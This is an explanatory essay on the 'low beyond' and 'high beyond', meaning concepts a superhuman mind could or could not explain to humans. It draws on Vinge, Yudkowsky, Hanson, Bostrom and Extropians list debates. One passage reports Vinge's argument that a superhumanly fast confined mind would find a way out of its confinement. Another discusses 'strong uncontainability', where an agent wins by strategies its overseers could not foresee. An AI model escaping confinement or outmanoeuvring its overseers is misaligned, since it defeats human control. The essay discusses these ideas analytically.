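# The Low Beyond and the High Beyond: What Could and Could Not Be Explained to Humans After a Singularity

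## The two terms and where they come from

The low beyond and the high beyond are two sets of concepts that no human has yet formed. The low beyond contains those that a teacher could still explain to a brilliant human, and the high beyond contains those that no explanation could bring any human to understand. Both terms are used in discussing the singularity, the arrival of minds more intelligent than humans, after which familiar ways of forecasting supposedly fail. A superhuman mind here means a machine or enhanced person that clearly exceeds the best humans at thinking in general. A mind that is only faster does not qualify. If it had ordinary human thoughts at a thousand times the usual speed, it would get more done, but its thoughts would be no harder to explain.

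In both definitions, the human may use paper and books, ask colleagues, leave arithmetic to a computer and spend a working life on the lessons. The definitions rule out only changing or extending the brain, because a person who did that might become one of the superhuman minds, and the question of what can be explained to humans would no longer apply.

A concept in the low beyond would be to us roughly what energy would have been to people in 1600. Nobody then had the modern concept, and an invisible quantity that passes from a falling weight to a turning paddle to warm water, with none lost, would have sounded odd even to the best natural philosopher. A patient teacher could still have explained it, probably within weeks, and the pupil would then have applied it to machines the teacher had never mentioned. Now suppose that a superhuman mind teaches today's physicists about another such quantity.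 They learn its name and rules, and they get the right answers when they put in the numbers the teacher supplies. Yet after thirty years of lessons, with every approach the teacher can devise, no physicist can explain why the rules hold or apply them to a case the teacher has not already worked. A concept in the high beyond would look like this, but so would a concept in the low beyond that was taught badly.

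Anyone who uses the two terms to describe the future claims that some concepts still unknown to us could be explained to us and that others could not. It is possible to believe either claim without the other. If only the first is true, the high beyond is empty and humans could learn everything a superhuman mind knows. This follows from the universality thesis, which holds that any mind past a certain threshold of generality can understand whatever any other mind can, given enough time and memory. If only the second is true, humans already have every concept they can understand, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that every science keeps producing new ones.

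The two claims also need different kinds of evidence. A single successful lesson, in which a machine forms a concept first and a person then learns it, proves that the low beyond had something in it. Proving the same of the high beyond would require ruling out every explanation that anyone might ever give to any human, and no number of failed lessons can do that. The case for the high beyond therefore rests far more on argument than on observation.

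### The wall across the future

The best-known source for the idea of an unknowable future is Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who also taught mathematics and computer science. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; the interface between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman; or biology might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

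Vinge argued that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress further, including progress in making more intelligent minds, and each round would take less time. Vinge took this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

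Vinge needed a further argument to show that people could not understand the results, and he drew it from the experience of science fiction writers like himself. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led to the unknowable within decades. Even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to beings who were no longer human. Vinge wrote that he had only analogies to offer for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

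Vinge's wall is good evidence about what humans can forecast, but much weaker evidence about what can be explained to them. A novelist who cannot work out in advance what superhuman minds will do may still be able to follow it afterwards, with a guide. Nobody in 1600 could have forecast a power station, but plenty of people then could have learned how one works. Everything behind the wall might lie in the low beyond.

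Another passage of the essay comes closer to the high beyond. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely. Vinge replied that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would surely find a way out. He called this faster thinking "weak superhumanity" (it falls short of a superhuman mind as defined above) and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He admitted that strong superhumanity was hard to describe precisely, but asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. If humans stood to strongly superhuman minds as dogs stand to humans, extra time and patient teaching would not help them understand, and the high beyond would contain a great deal. The essay poses this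 comparison but does not argue that humans are limited in the way dogs are.

Five years later Vinge stated the position more modestly. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson led a debate about the singularity on the Extropians email list, a forum for technological optimists. Vinge replied that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. Progress that is less understandable may still be possible to learn, since people learn quantum mechanics every year even though it is less understandable than the steam engine. Hanson was disappointed, and answered that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans.

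The word "singularity" had a confused history by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, recounted it in a letter to a programming magazine, *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001). In this account, the term first described a mathematical function going to infinity, and then the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Vinge took it over for the point where extrapolation breaks down and "the world will pass beyond our understanding". Others then fitted curves to computing power or world population and also used the word for the date at which a curve shot up to infinity. According to the letter, Vinge was the first to use the word about the future. Vinge's own essay cites an earlier use, a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that Stanislaw Ulam reported in the 1950s, though Vinge thought that von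 Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind.

Vinge's phrase about extrapolation and understanding combines two failures that can occur separately, and early writing on the subject kept combining them. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced a web page meant to emphasize the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and the futility of discussing life after the singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, listed this as one of several positions, under the name "Event Horizon". Its reasoning is that a dog, a Neanderthal or a nineteenth-century human could not predict what comes after the singularity, so neither can we.

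That list is a good argument for having two terms. The nineteenth-century human failed to predict the twentieth century but could have learned its physics from a decent textbook. The dog could have learned none of it. As examples of failed prediction the two belong together, and as examples of failed understanding they have almost nothing in common. The low beyond is for what the nineteenth-century human lacked, the high beyond for what the dog lacks. (Where the Neanderthal belongs is anyone's guess.)

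A creature can also predict behaviour it doesn't understand. Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out on the Extropians email list that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and that fleas, lice and cockroaches have long thrived around people, though none of them knows what a human is. He concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding the thoughts behind it.

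Yudkowsky's later essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) is more careful. It holds that no aspect of the singularity is "knowably understandable". On this view, there could still be a large low beyond, but no one can tell in advance which parts of the future belong to it. The essay then offers a solution, in human terms, to the worry that an endless life would become boring.

### The Zones of Thought

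Science fiction has mostly assumed the stronger view, that transcended beings and their affairs cannot be comprehended. SF Encyclopedia's *Transcendence* describes this as the genre's general consensus and makes the singularity incomprehensible to earlier minds "by definition". A definition cannot establish whether the high beyond is empty. The assumption also creates a practical difficulty for novelists, because a plot needs characters readers can follow, and a galaxy old enough to hold many civilisations ought to be full of beings readers cannot understand.

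The two terms come from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where he got around the difficulty by dividing the Milky Way into four concentric regions, the Zones of Thought, each with its own physical laws. The characters do not know whether the zones are natural or artificial.

| Zone | Where it lies | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic centre | Only minimal intelligence of any kind |
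| Slow Zone | Outside the Depths; includes Earth | Biological intelligence at the human level, but no true artificial intelligence and no travel or signals faster than light |
| The Beyond | Outside the Slow Zone; runs from the Bottom through the Middle to the High Beyond | Artificial intelligence, and travel and communication faster than light |
| The Transcend | The outermost region, including the galactic halo | Superintelligent beings, called Powers, whose activities are a mystery to everyone below |

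A civilisation in the Beyond that reaches its own singularity can become a Power, and Powers always move out to the Transcend, which leaves the Beyond free for humans, traders and wars. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called the zones an ad hoc method of getting mortals and Powers into the same story. He admired its audacity but marked the idea "not plausible" as an account of the real universe. He still used the book's vocabulary in his own forecasts, including "Transcend Point" for the stage at which each gain in a machine's intelligence improves its efficiency enough to produce a further gain at least as large. The page that first used "low beyond" and "high beyond" in the sense defined above has not been found, and the definition's author is unknown.

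The borrowed terms keep the novel's idea of levels but drop most of the rest. In the novel, the limits are physical and depend on location. Advanced computers work less and less well as a ship moves towards the galactic centre, and a crew that strayed into the Depths would lose its human intelligence and be unable to steer out again. In the borrowed sense, a limit, if one exists, lies in the relation between a concept and the human brain, so it is the same on Earth as in the galactic halo.

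The edges of the zones can also shift. Near the end of the book, a device extends the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years and wrecks thousands of civilisations. The boundary between explainable and inexplicable concepts, however, would stay fixed as long as human brains did not change. The low beyond would still shrink, because a concept leaves it once somebody learns it.

The upper term is the more confusing one for readers of the novel, because humans live in Vinge's High Beyond. One human civilisation there, Straumli Realm, sends researchers one level up, to an ancient archive in the lower Transcend. They are not equipped to deal with what is there, and they accidentally wake a hostile superintelligence. The borrowed "high beyond", the set of things no human could understand, is therefore closer to the novel's Transcend than to its High Beyond.

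In an early attempt to apply the High Beyond to real life, Damien Sullivan drew the line between the levels in a different place again. He noted in a post of 13 September 1998 to the Extropians email list that civilisations in the High Beyond sell artifacts that nobody lower down can produce, "even when understood there", and take raw materials and art in return. The individuals are much the same at both levels, but conditions higher up allow more bandwidth between people and computers, and so more complex organisation, which the lower regions cannot copy. Sullivan saw the same pattern in trade between Western economies and the rest of the world, where literacy, general trust, reliable contracts and working prices play the role of the novel's physics.

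Sullivan distinguishes what people can understand from what they can make. An engineer may know exactly how a chip factory works but be unable to build one without the suppliers, the money and several thousand trained staff. Every artifact in the novel's High Beyond could likewise be something humans can understand but not make, in which case all the concepts behind these artifacts would belong to the low beyond. People can also make things they don't understand. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

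Another remark in the same post is more relevant to the high beyond. Sullivan had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he inferred that companies are already superintelligences of a sort, able to produce things too big for a human mind to grasp. But a 747 is hard to understand because it has so many parts. Somebody designed each part and could explain it to another competent engineer, and students learn the ideas involved, such as lift or metal fatigue. No single engineer has time to learn all the parts. A concept in the high beyond would have to remain impossible to explain to humans even if it were divided into lessons.

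## Understanding told apart from predicting, checking and inventing

A lesson can teach someone to operate a machine, predict what it will do or confirm that its output is right without teaching them why it works. Much of what people say about the limits of human understanding after a singularity is evidence about one of these other abilities. This section distinguishes six abilities, using the example of an air conditioner shown to a clever eleventh-century householder.

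| Ability | What it takes | The householder and the air conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Saying in advance what a thing will do | Expects the room to cool soon after the box starts to hum |
| Using | Getting the result one wants from it | Turns the dial until the room is comfortable |
| Checking | Establishing by some test that it works or is correct | Compares how fast butter melts in this room and in the next |
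| Following | Confirming each step of an explanation or computation, without necessarily seeing the whole | Agrees, stage by stage, that a gas heats up when squeezed, loses that heat outdoors and turns cold when it expands again indoors |
| Grasping | Understanding it as a whole, so that one can say why it holds and apply it to new cases | Works out that the same machine, turned round, would warm the house in winter |
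| Inventing | Arriving at it with nobody to explain it | Designs one without ever having seen one |

In the definitions of the low beyond and the high beyond, understanding a concept means grasping it. People can predict, check or invent something without grasping it. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from an eighteen-year cycle in their records, apparently without any geometrical picture of the Earth's shadow. Doctors used aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. A student can check every line of a proof, as a computer would, and be unable to say afterwards what the idea was. Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in 1900 to make a formula fit the radiation from hot bodies, and spent years trying to find out what it meant.

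People can also understand a system without being able to predict it. A physicist can write down the equations of a double pendulum (one rod hinged to the end of another) and explain every term, but cannot say where the pendulum will be after a minute of wild swinging, because tiny errors in measuring its starting position grow too fast.

Checking a result is different from following the reasoning behind it, though the two are easily confused. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. Anyone present could check this by long multiplication, but they had no reasoning to follow because Cole did not put his several years of work on the blackboard.

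In 1998 Yudkowsky used a shorter list: representing a thing, noticing something about it, understanding it and inventing it. Cole's number shows why noticing belongs on the list. Marin Mersenne listed it as a prime in 1644, and for more than 250 years mathematicians could write the number out in full, but nobody found its factors. Some of what a superhuman mind knows may likewise concern things humans can already represent, and the teacher would only need to point out what they haven't noticed.

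### Which humans, how much time and what help

Whether humans can grasp a concept depends on which humans one means. The low beyond is defined by what a brilliant human could grasp. By the standard of the average person, much of existing mathematics would probably count as beyond human understanding, even though humans wrote it. A concept that only one person in ten million could ever grasp (roughly eight hundred people now alive) would still belong to the low beyond.

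It is harder to decide whether a group understands something. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, Robin Hanson argued that one person can perhaps cope with only so much complexity, but that the species has no such limit, since groups already understand things that none of their members understands alone. If a hundred specialists each grasp one part of a theory and, by passing results to one another, answer every new question correctly, then together they do everything that grasping requires, though none of them can say why the whole theory holds. But if that counts as understanding, a group that included a superhuman machine would understand whatever the machine did, however little the human members contributed. The question of what humans could understand therefore has an interesting answer only if it is asked about a single person.

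What a person can understand also depends on how much time they have. Many concepts that nobody could learn in an afternoon are easy to learn in a year, and some that would take three hundred years are out of reach only because people die. But a student who stayed sane and curious through a million years of lessons might no longer have a human mind, so asking what a person could grasp given forever may not tell us what humans can understand. Vinge remarked in 1998 that he could imagine living a thousand or even ten thousand years, but that to live a million he would have to become something greater.

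Almost everyone who went to school can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, though hardly anyone can do it in their head. Paper also helps people understand, because they can see the intermediate results instead of holding them all in memory. But someone who relies on a device that answers every question about a theory is only using the theory, not understanding it. To test whether a pupil understands, one can leave them the books and the calculator, send the teacher away, and set a case that the lessons did not cover.

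From here on, a concept counts as understandable to humans if at least one person with an unaltered brain could grasp it within about fifty years of study and then handle new cases without the teacher. The person may use any external tools.

This reading makes the universality thesis slightly weaker than it first appears. The thesis is that understanding is possible "given enough time and memory". A concept that took three hundred years to teach would be consistent with the thesis but still lie in the high beyond, because no human would live long enough to learn it. The obstacle would be a lack of time, whereas a dog could not learn calculus however long it lived. Anyone arguing for the high beyond should specify which kind of obstacle they have found.

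### Comprehensible but not inventable

Yudkowsky distinguished understanding from inventing in what he called a technical definition of smartness. He offered it on the Extropians list on 3 December 1996, in an argument about whether belief in the singularity was a form of worship. The definition covers what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, so the definition shouldn't be taken as his present view, but it is still a convenient way to sort the cases.

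The definition uses "semantic primitives", the basic units in which a mind thinks. In a follow-up post, Yudkowsky gave visual images, motor skills and causal links as examples. A mind combines these units into larger structures. It can recognise a unit or a structure it is shown, or produce one itself, which makes four abilities.

| | When somebody shows it | When the mind produces it alone |
|---|---|---|
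| A basic unit | Obvious in retrospect | Obvious |
| A structure built from units | Comprehensible | Inventable |

A chess player sees at once that a knight is attacking two pieces. The player may miss another strong move until an opponent plays it, but then understand it without explanation. The player could never have invented a grandmaster's ten-move sacrifice, but can understand it with a detailed commentary.

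Yudkowsky compared the difference between inventable and comprehensible to the difference between P and NP, two classes of problem in computer science. One NP problem is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list of fifty twenty-digit whole numbers add up exactly to a given total. There are 2<sup>50</sup> possible selections, about 1.1 quadrillion, because each number can be either included or left out. A computer that tried a million a second would need almost 36 years to try them all, and with ten more numbers it would need more than 36,000 years. But checking a proposed selection from the original list takes at most forty-nine additions. There are faster ways to search, but with every method known in 1996 the hardest cases became hopeless as the list and the numbers on it grew longer.

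P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check a proposed answer by solving the problem and comparing. By 1996 nobody had proved that NP contains anything outside P, but most computer scientists expected it did. By analogy, a mind should be able to comprehend far more than it can invent.

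The analogy illustrates checking better than understanding. Someone who adds up the chosen numbers knows that the selection works but learns nothing about why, because there may be no reason beyond the sum. The analogy also suggests a difficulty that Yudkowsky did not mention. If no selection adds up to the total, there may be no short proof of that. Some of what a superhuman mind discovered might likewise have no brief explanation to give a human.

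Eric Watt Forste, another member of the list, objected that a "measure of smartness" seemed empty if it proposed no way of measuring anything, and that intelligence was probably a cluster of distinct skills. Yudkowsky answered that the SAT, the American college admission test, measures the ability to trace single causal links, though he did not know why, and that Rubik's Cube could probably measure the handling of visual units. This reply is weak, and he never showed that the definition could work as a measure. He largely agreed that intelligence is a cluster of skills, saying that a person might be good with images and bad with movements, and that he himself could trace single causal links but not long chains. If so, the boundary may lie further out in some subjects than in others, and what a person can learn in geometry may be a poor guide to where the boundary lies in biology.

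The low beyond seems to belong in the lower row of the table, as something humans can comprehend but not invent. This is an interpretation, since Yudkowsky was not writing about the low beyond, and the fit is imperfect. The low beyond contains every explainable concept that humans have not yet formed, including some they would have reached by themselves next year. The more interesting concepts are those they would never have reached.

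When we say humans could "never" invent an explanation, we mean they could not find it in the time humanity will have. If a person could recognise a good explanation on reading it, humanity could in principle find it by writing out every possible page and reading them all. But a page of 2,000 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, can be filled in 27<sup>2000</sup> ways, a number with more than 2,800 digits. A teacher who hands over the right page saves humans a search they could not have finished.

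The example of the householder's air conditioner comes from two descriptions of this gap. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page from a reference site about AI alignment, imagines showing people of the eleventh century a sketch of the machine without running or explaining it. They would understand a proposal to run cool river water over the surfaces of a house, but they would not recognise the sketch as a clever solution, because they lack the facts that make it work. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can win by options that people did not imagine, could not invent and would not understand if they glimpsed them in advance. According to LessWrong's *strong uncontainability*, a shorter treatment on the discussion forum of that name, even somebody who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would not expect it to cool anything until told how pressure relates to temperature.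 Since an explanation can supply that missing fact, an agent could be strongly uncontainable even if all its strategies lay in the low beyond rather than the high beyond.

Yudkowsky's 1996 post does try to get further, with what he called a perceptual transcend, a change in which everything a mind could comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect and everything it could invent becomes obvious. The structures of one generation become the basic units of the next. A mind one perceptual transcend from now would perceive the whole of human knowledge in a single flash, as people now take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, since it would only require automating the handling of existing structures. He left open whether the new minds would also have qualitatively new kinds of structure, but argued that it hardly mattered, because structures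 of the old kind built from the new units would already be enough to make a Power like those in Vinge's novel.

If a structure joins ten units, then after one perceptual transcend each unit is itself a former structure, and a new structure contains a hundred of the old units. After five transcends, it contains a million. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains could not comprehend the new units and could only simulate them through billions of years of labour.

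However, humans compress their thoughts in the same way. A fluent reader takes in words without spelling them out, and a physics student who first builds up the idea of acceleration from distances and times soon uses it as a single concept. A teacher could unpack one of the new units into its ten parts, wait until the pupil handled it easily, and go on to the next. The perceptual transcend doesn't rule this out, but it does suggest that the course might be too long for one life. That would put the concept in the high beyond for lack of time, the less interesting of the two reasons. The post gives no calculation for the billions of years, and Yudkowsky said in it that he had invented perceptual transcends in maybe thirty seconds.

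Damien Sullivan took up the idea in 1998 and thought it proved little. He imagined a Power that found our most advanced theorems obvious because its designers had wired them in. Humans may have something similar for the number line, with neurons laid out in order, and dogs probably do too. Unlike dogs, humans can reason about numbers beyond any they have wired in, including the sizes of infinite sets. A mind with an instinct for infinite sizes would reach the same truths as humans, but sooner and with less effort. Sullivan's reply holds for any Power whose new units come from human knowledge. It is weaker if the later layers contain kinds of structure that humans have never had, a possibility Yudkowsky left open.

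### Unpredictable and incomprehensible

In 1998, critics attacked Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity is "unknowable". Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited thirty-four people to comment and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians list. In his replies, Vinge noted that people usually doubted whether machines could reach the human level at all, whereas these commentators mostly objected to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

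In a September 1997 post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already pointed out a flaw in defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Under that definition, whether there is a singularity depends on who is predicting and when. If Bostrom found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if computing power exploded and everything else changed as predicted.

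In his 1998 comment, Bostrom distinguished three claims associated with the word "singularity": that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will appear, and that nobody can know what follows. If the first two came true and the third proved false, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or there had been one and Vinge was wrong about it. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because this created a mental block. It also undermined any effort to make the singularity go well, since nobody can steer towards a good outcome if no present action has foreseeable consequences.

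Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also predicted that economic reasoning would apply if there were several competing agents, and that because people would create the first superintelligences, the creators' values would probably shape what the world became. Each prediction is open to dispute (a superintelligence might not want to expand), but his argument holds as long as there is some reason to think one future more likely than another.

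He also conceded that even if people knew the future would contain the greatest possible amount of pleasure, they might not understand intuitively what living in it would be like. In that sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, even if we could predict much of their behaviour. The example fits the high beyond a little awkwardly, because it concerns what an experience feels like. A person blind from birth can understand the physics and physiology of colour vision without knowing what red looks like, and nobody concludes from this that colour vision is beyond human understanding.

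Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, split Vinge's position differently. One part, which he called the "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis", holds that once AI dominates every area in which human superiority has mattered, humans will be unable to make predictions. Despite its name, the hypothesis is only about prediction. Nielsen openly took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued against that.

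For Nielsen, predicting means giving different probabilities to different futures. The result of the 1996 election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole was not certain in advance, but no well-informed person thought the two were equally likely to win. Forecasts about dominant machines could be of this kind, and physics can help by ruling out some possibilities. Special relativity gives strong grounds for expecting that no machine will signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups proved, from facts physicists had known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. That limit applies to a superhuman mind too. These are good arguments that prediction would not fail completely, but they don't show whether humans could understand the machines' ideas. Nielsen also warned that understanding something does not necessarily make it predictable.

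Hal Finney pointed out that insects live successfully around people they do not understand. He thought that insects probably have no understanding in our sense at all, so the popular comparison (we will be to posthumans as insects are to us) cannot show that our understanding will fail. To make the comparison work, we have to replace understanding with something insects do have, such as a model of the world built into their behaviour. We can then ask whether that model is right about humans on the matters it covers. A butterfly's model treats a human as a possible threat to be avoided, which is about right for a butterfly.

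This predictive success is fragile, though. In early 1944 Allied health teams dusted more than a million people in Naples with DDT to kill the lice that spread typhus. A louse could not have predicted this from its model of people, however well that model had worked for thousands of years. A simple model of superhuman minds might likewise be reliable only until those minds did something new.

Some members of the list resisted the distinction. In July 1998 one contributor said that gods are by definition incomprehensible to us, and that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Chess computers are a clear counterexample, because people can understand them without being able to predict their moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* discusses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee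 its moves, because anyone who could do that could play as well as the machine by copying them. They still knew how it chose its moves and that it would choose them in order to win, so they could predict the result of a game better than any single move.

Arbital makes the point precise with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each move, a human player writes down how probable each of Deep Blue's legal moves seems, for instance 5 per cent for each of twenty. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. The player therefore has the same forecast for either machine's next move, but should expect the game to go differently. When Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the player should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue rated that move above all the others and it probably leads to an advantage the player missed. When RandomBlue makes the same move, the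 player should be pleased, because it was chosen at random and is probably bad.

None of this counts against Vinge on one reading of him. Another July post, by a contributor to the same list, argued that the horizon he worried about was being unable to imagine the possibilities at all. Being unable to predict which of them would come true was ordinary, since people in 1798 could not predict 1898 either. Being unable to imagine the possibilities would be a failure of invention, and the air conditioner shows that a teacher can make up for such a failure.

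By the end of the exchange, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in at least a general way, perhaps slowly, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He also described a superhuman that might be easier to understand than people expected. Its conscious part would be hardly deeper than a person, and its extraordinary intuition would come from unconsciously processing vast amounts of information. Such a mind might be a poor teacher, because it could reach the right answer without being able to explain how, much as a person can recognise a face without knowing how.

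### The simplicity barrier

Yudkowsky contributed to the same debate and later expanded his comments into the 1998 essay that also lists the four abilities. In it he names two obstacles to understanding the singularity. The complexity barrier is that there are processes a human brain cannot understand. The simplicity barrier is the loss of the background assumptions that people's thinking about the world depends on.

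He argued that people usually imagine the future by altering the present. Programmers also tend to alter what they already have, since they seldom have the patience to rewrite a large program from scratch. But the more control and insight they have, the more old code they throw away. When a programmer automates what they used to do by hand, a few small files replace masses of repetitive code. A superintelligence could delegate boring work and would have no reason to alter something it could rebuild. An old invention would survive only if the superintelligence would have come up with it anyway.

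Yudkowsky listed three foundations that would disappear after a singularity: evolution, large-scale physics and game theory. Design would replace evolution because it would by then do the job better. Large-scale physics would disappear because it is wasteful: a basketball in flight uses septillions of particles to produce a curve that a small computation could supply. Game theory, the study of how agents choose when outcomes depend on each other's choices, would no longer describe anything familiar, and the social emotions and the societies that rest on them would disappear too. Almost everything people take for granted goes back to one of these three, so even a small change in one would have widening effects. He made an exception for a singularity that left humans as they are, in which case the old assumptions would still hold around them.

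This is a good argument about forecasting. It explains why stories about the far future tend to contain markets, rivalries and office politics, and why including them is probably a mistake. As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposes that anyone arguing about life after the singularity should be able to explain the argument to a machine that starts with no assumptions.

Yudkowsky also took the barrier to be an obstacle to understanding, but his argument for this is much weaker. Pure mathematics does without all three foundations. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes involves no evolution, basketballs or rivals, and schoolchildren grasp it. People have also lost foundations before. Physicists used to believe that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on who is watching. Einstein's 1905 theory overturned that belief, which was a shock, but undergraduates now learn the theory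 in a few weeks. Yudkowsky also weakens his own case by explaining what each loss would consist of in a paragraph or two that a reader can follow. A world rebuilt without the accidents of history might even be easier to explain than ours, because there would be fewer of them to learn.

One part of the argument does concern comprehension. People make sense of other minds largely by imagining themselves in the same position, with the same hopes and fears. Yudkowsky asked what would be left of hope or fear in a mind that instantly knew the probability of every statement. If nothing would be left, this method would fail with superhuman minds, and people would have to study them from outside, as they study thunderstorms. The lessons would then be slower and less comfortable, but they would be impossible only if human brains could not represent what the lessons were about, a limit called the complexity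 barrier.

Yudkowsky ended by saying that the singularity is beyond our comprehension. Shortly before that, he had limited the claim to the internal processes of superhuman minds. He left open whether humans could understand the goals of such minds, though he thought it improbable that any of his caveats would apply. He also said he might even bet that their outwardly visible behaviour would follow a few simple rules that anyone could understand.

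## The comparison with animals and the idea of closed minds

People usually suspect that human brains cannot represent some things because other animals' brains plainly can't. Nobody will ever bring a goldfish to understand an election, and it would be odd if humans were the first species with no such limits. The argument runs like this:

1. Members of other species cannot form some of the concepts humans have, however well somebody teaches them.
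2. The reason lies in their brains, which evolved because they helped animals survive and breed, and most facts about the world make no difference to that.
3. Human brains evolved in the same way.
4. Therefore human brains probably cannot form some concepts either.

Few people in this debate deny that animals have such limits or that human brains evolved. The doubtful step is inferring from this shared origin that humans have the same kind of limit. A million years ago, similar reasoning would have led to the conclusion that no animal would ever leave the atmosphere, since every species had evolved to live on or near the Earth. That conclusion would have been wrong because humans learned to build rockets. The argument gives some reason to expect limits in humans, but a relevant difference between humans and other animals could defeat it, and most of the dispute is about whether there is one.

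### Goldfish and chimpanzees

In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) asked Vinge what he meant by a singularity. Vinge answered that once machines became smarter than any human, the closest analogy would be the rise of humans within the animal kingdom, and that things beyond that point were "completely unknowable". In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban (2024) published a March 2008 conversation in which Vinge used his best-known example, that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing in that interview.

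Vinge acknowledged that this might not matter if people also became smarter. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve" and would understand quite clearly what was going on. He may have been right, but what he understood with an enhanced brain would not show what unenhanced humans can learn.

Chimpanzees are a more interesting comparison because they are much closer to us. In 2005, Nick Bostrom suggested that humans may be unable to form a realistic intuitive understanding of posthuman life, just as chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophies or the complexities of human society. He added that this did not require posthumans to have any concept that finite sentences of our language could not express. He compared the obstacle to the lack of brainpower that prevents us from visualising a 200-dimensional sphere or reading and remembering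 every book in the Library of Congress.

Neither comparison reaches the high beyond. The library is a problem of quantity, like the Boeing 747, which no single engineer fully knows. The sphere is hard to picture but not especially hard to understand. The volume of an ordinary ball grows as the cube of its radius, and the volume of a 200-dimensional ball grows as the 200th power. If the 200-dimensional ball's radius shrinks by one per cent, its volume falls to 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent, of what it was. So nearly 87 per cent of the original volume lay in the outermost hundredth of the radius. Nobody can visualise a ball with almost all its volume so near the surface, but anyone who followed the calculation knows why the volume is there and can work out the figure for 300 dimensions, which is about 95 per cent.

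Bostrom also suggested that philosophers might have failed to settle the big traditional questions because humans aren't clever enough. Even if he is right, humans may still be able to understand answers they could not come up with themselves.

### Hanson's threshold

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Robin Hanson objected to the comparison with goldfish. He doubted that minds form a single ranking in which each is unable to understand any mind far above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans have a general ability to use language, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. How well a mind with this general ability understands another mind depends mainly on how much it knows about minds.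 Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us, so in effect he expected them to lie in the low beyond.

Hanson (1998) had already objected to the comparison with ants in *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post from that July. He argued that if a superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, psychology, AI and the other sciences of mind would have failed terribly. But these sciences, he said, had produced many useful concepts for classifying and understanding minds.

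This is a good reply to the goldfish comparison, but it is about understanding minds, while the high beyond is about understanding what those minds know. A psychologist might know very well what sort of mind a number theorist has and still be unable to learn number theory.

One of Hanson's examples also supports his argument less than it seems to. He remarked that some really stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail, and he mentioned CYC, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. Such a program stores statements and derives consequences from them, which is closer to following an explanation than to grasping it. If crossing the threshold guarantees only this ability, humans could be far past the threshold and still be unable to grasp some concepts.

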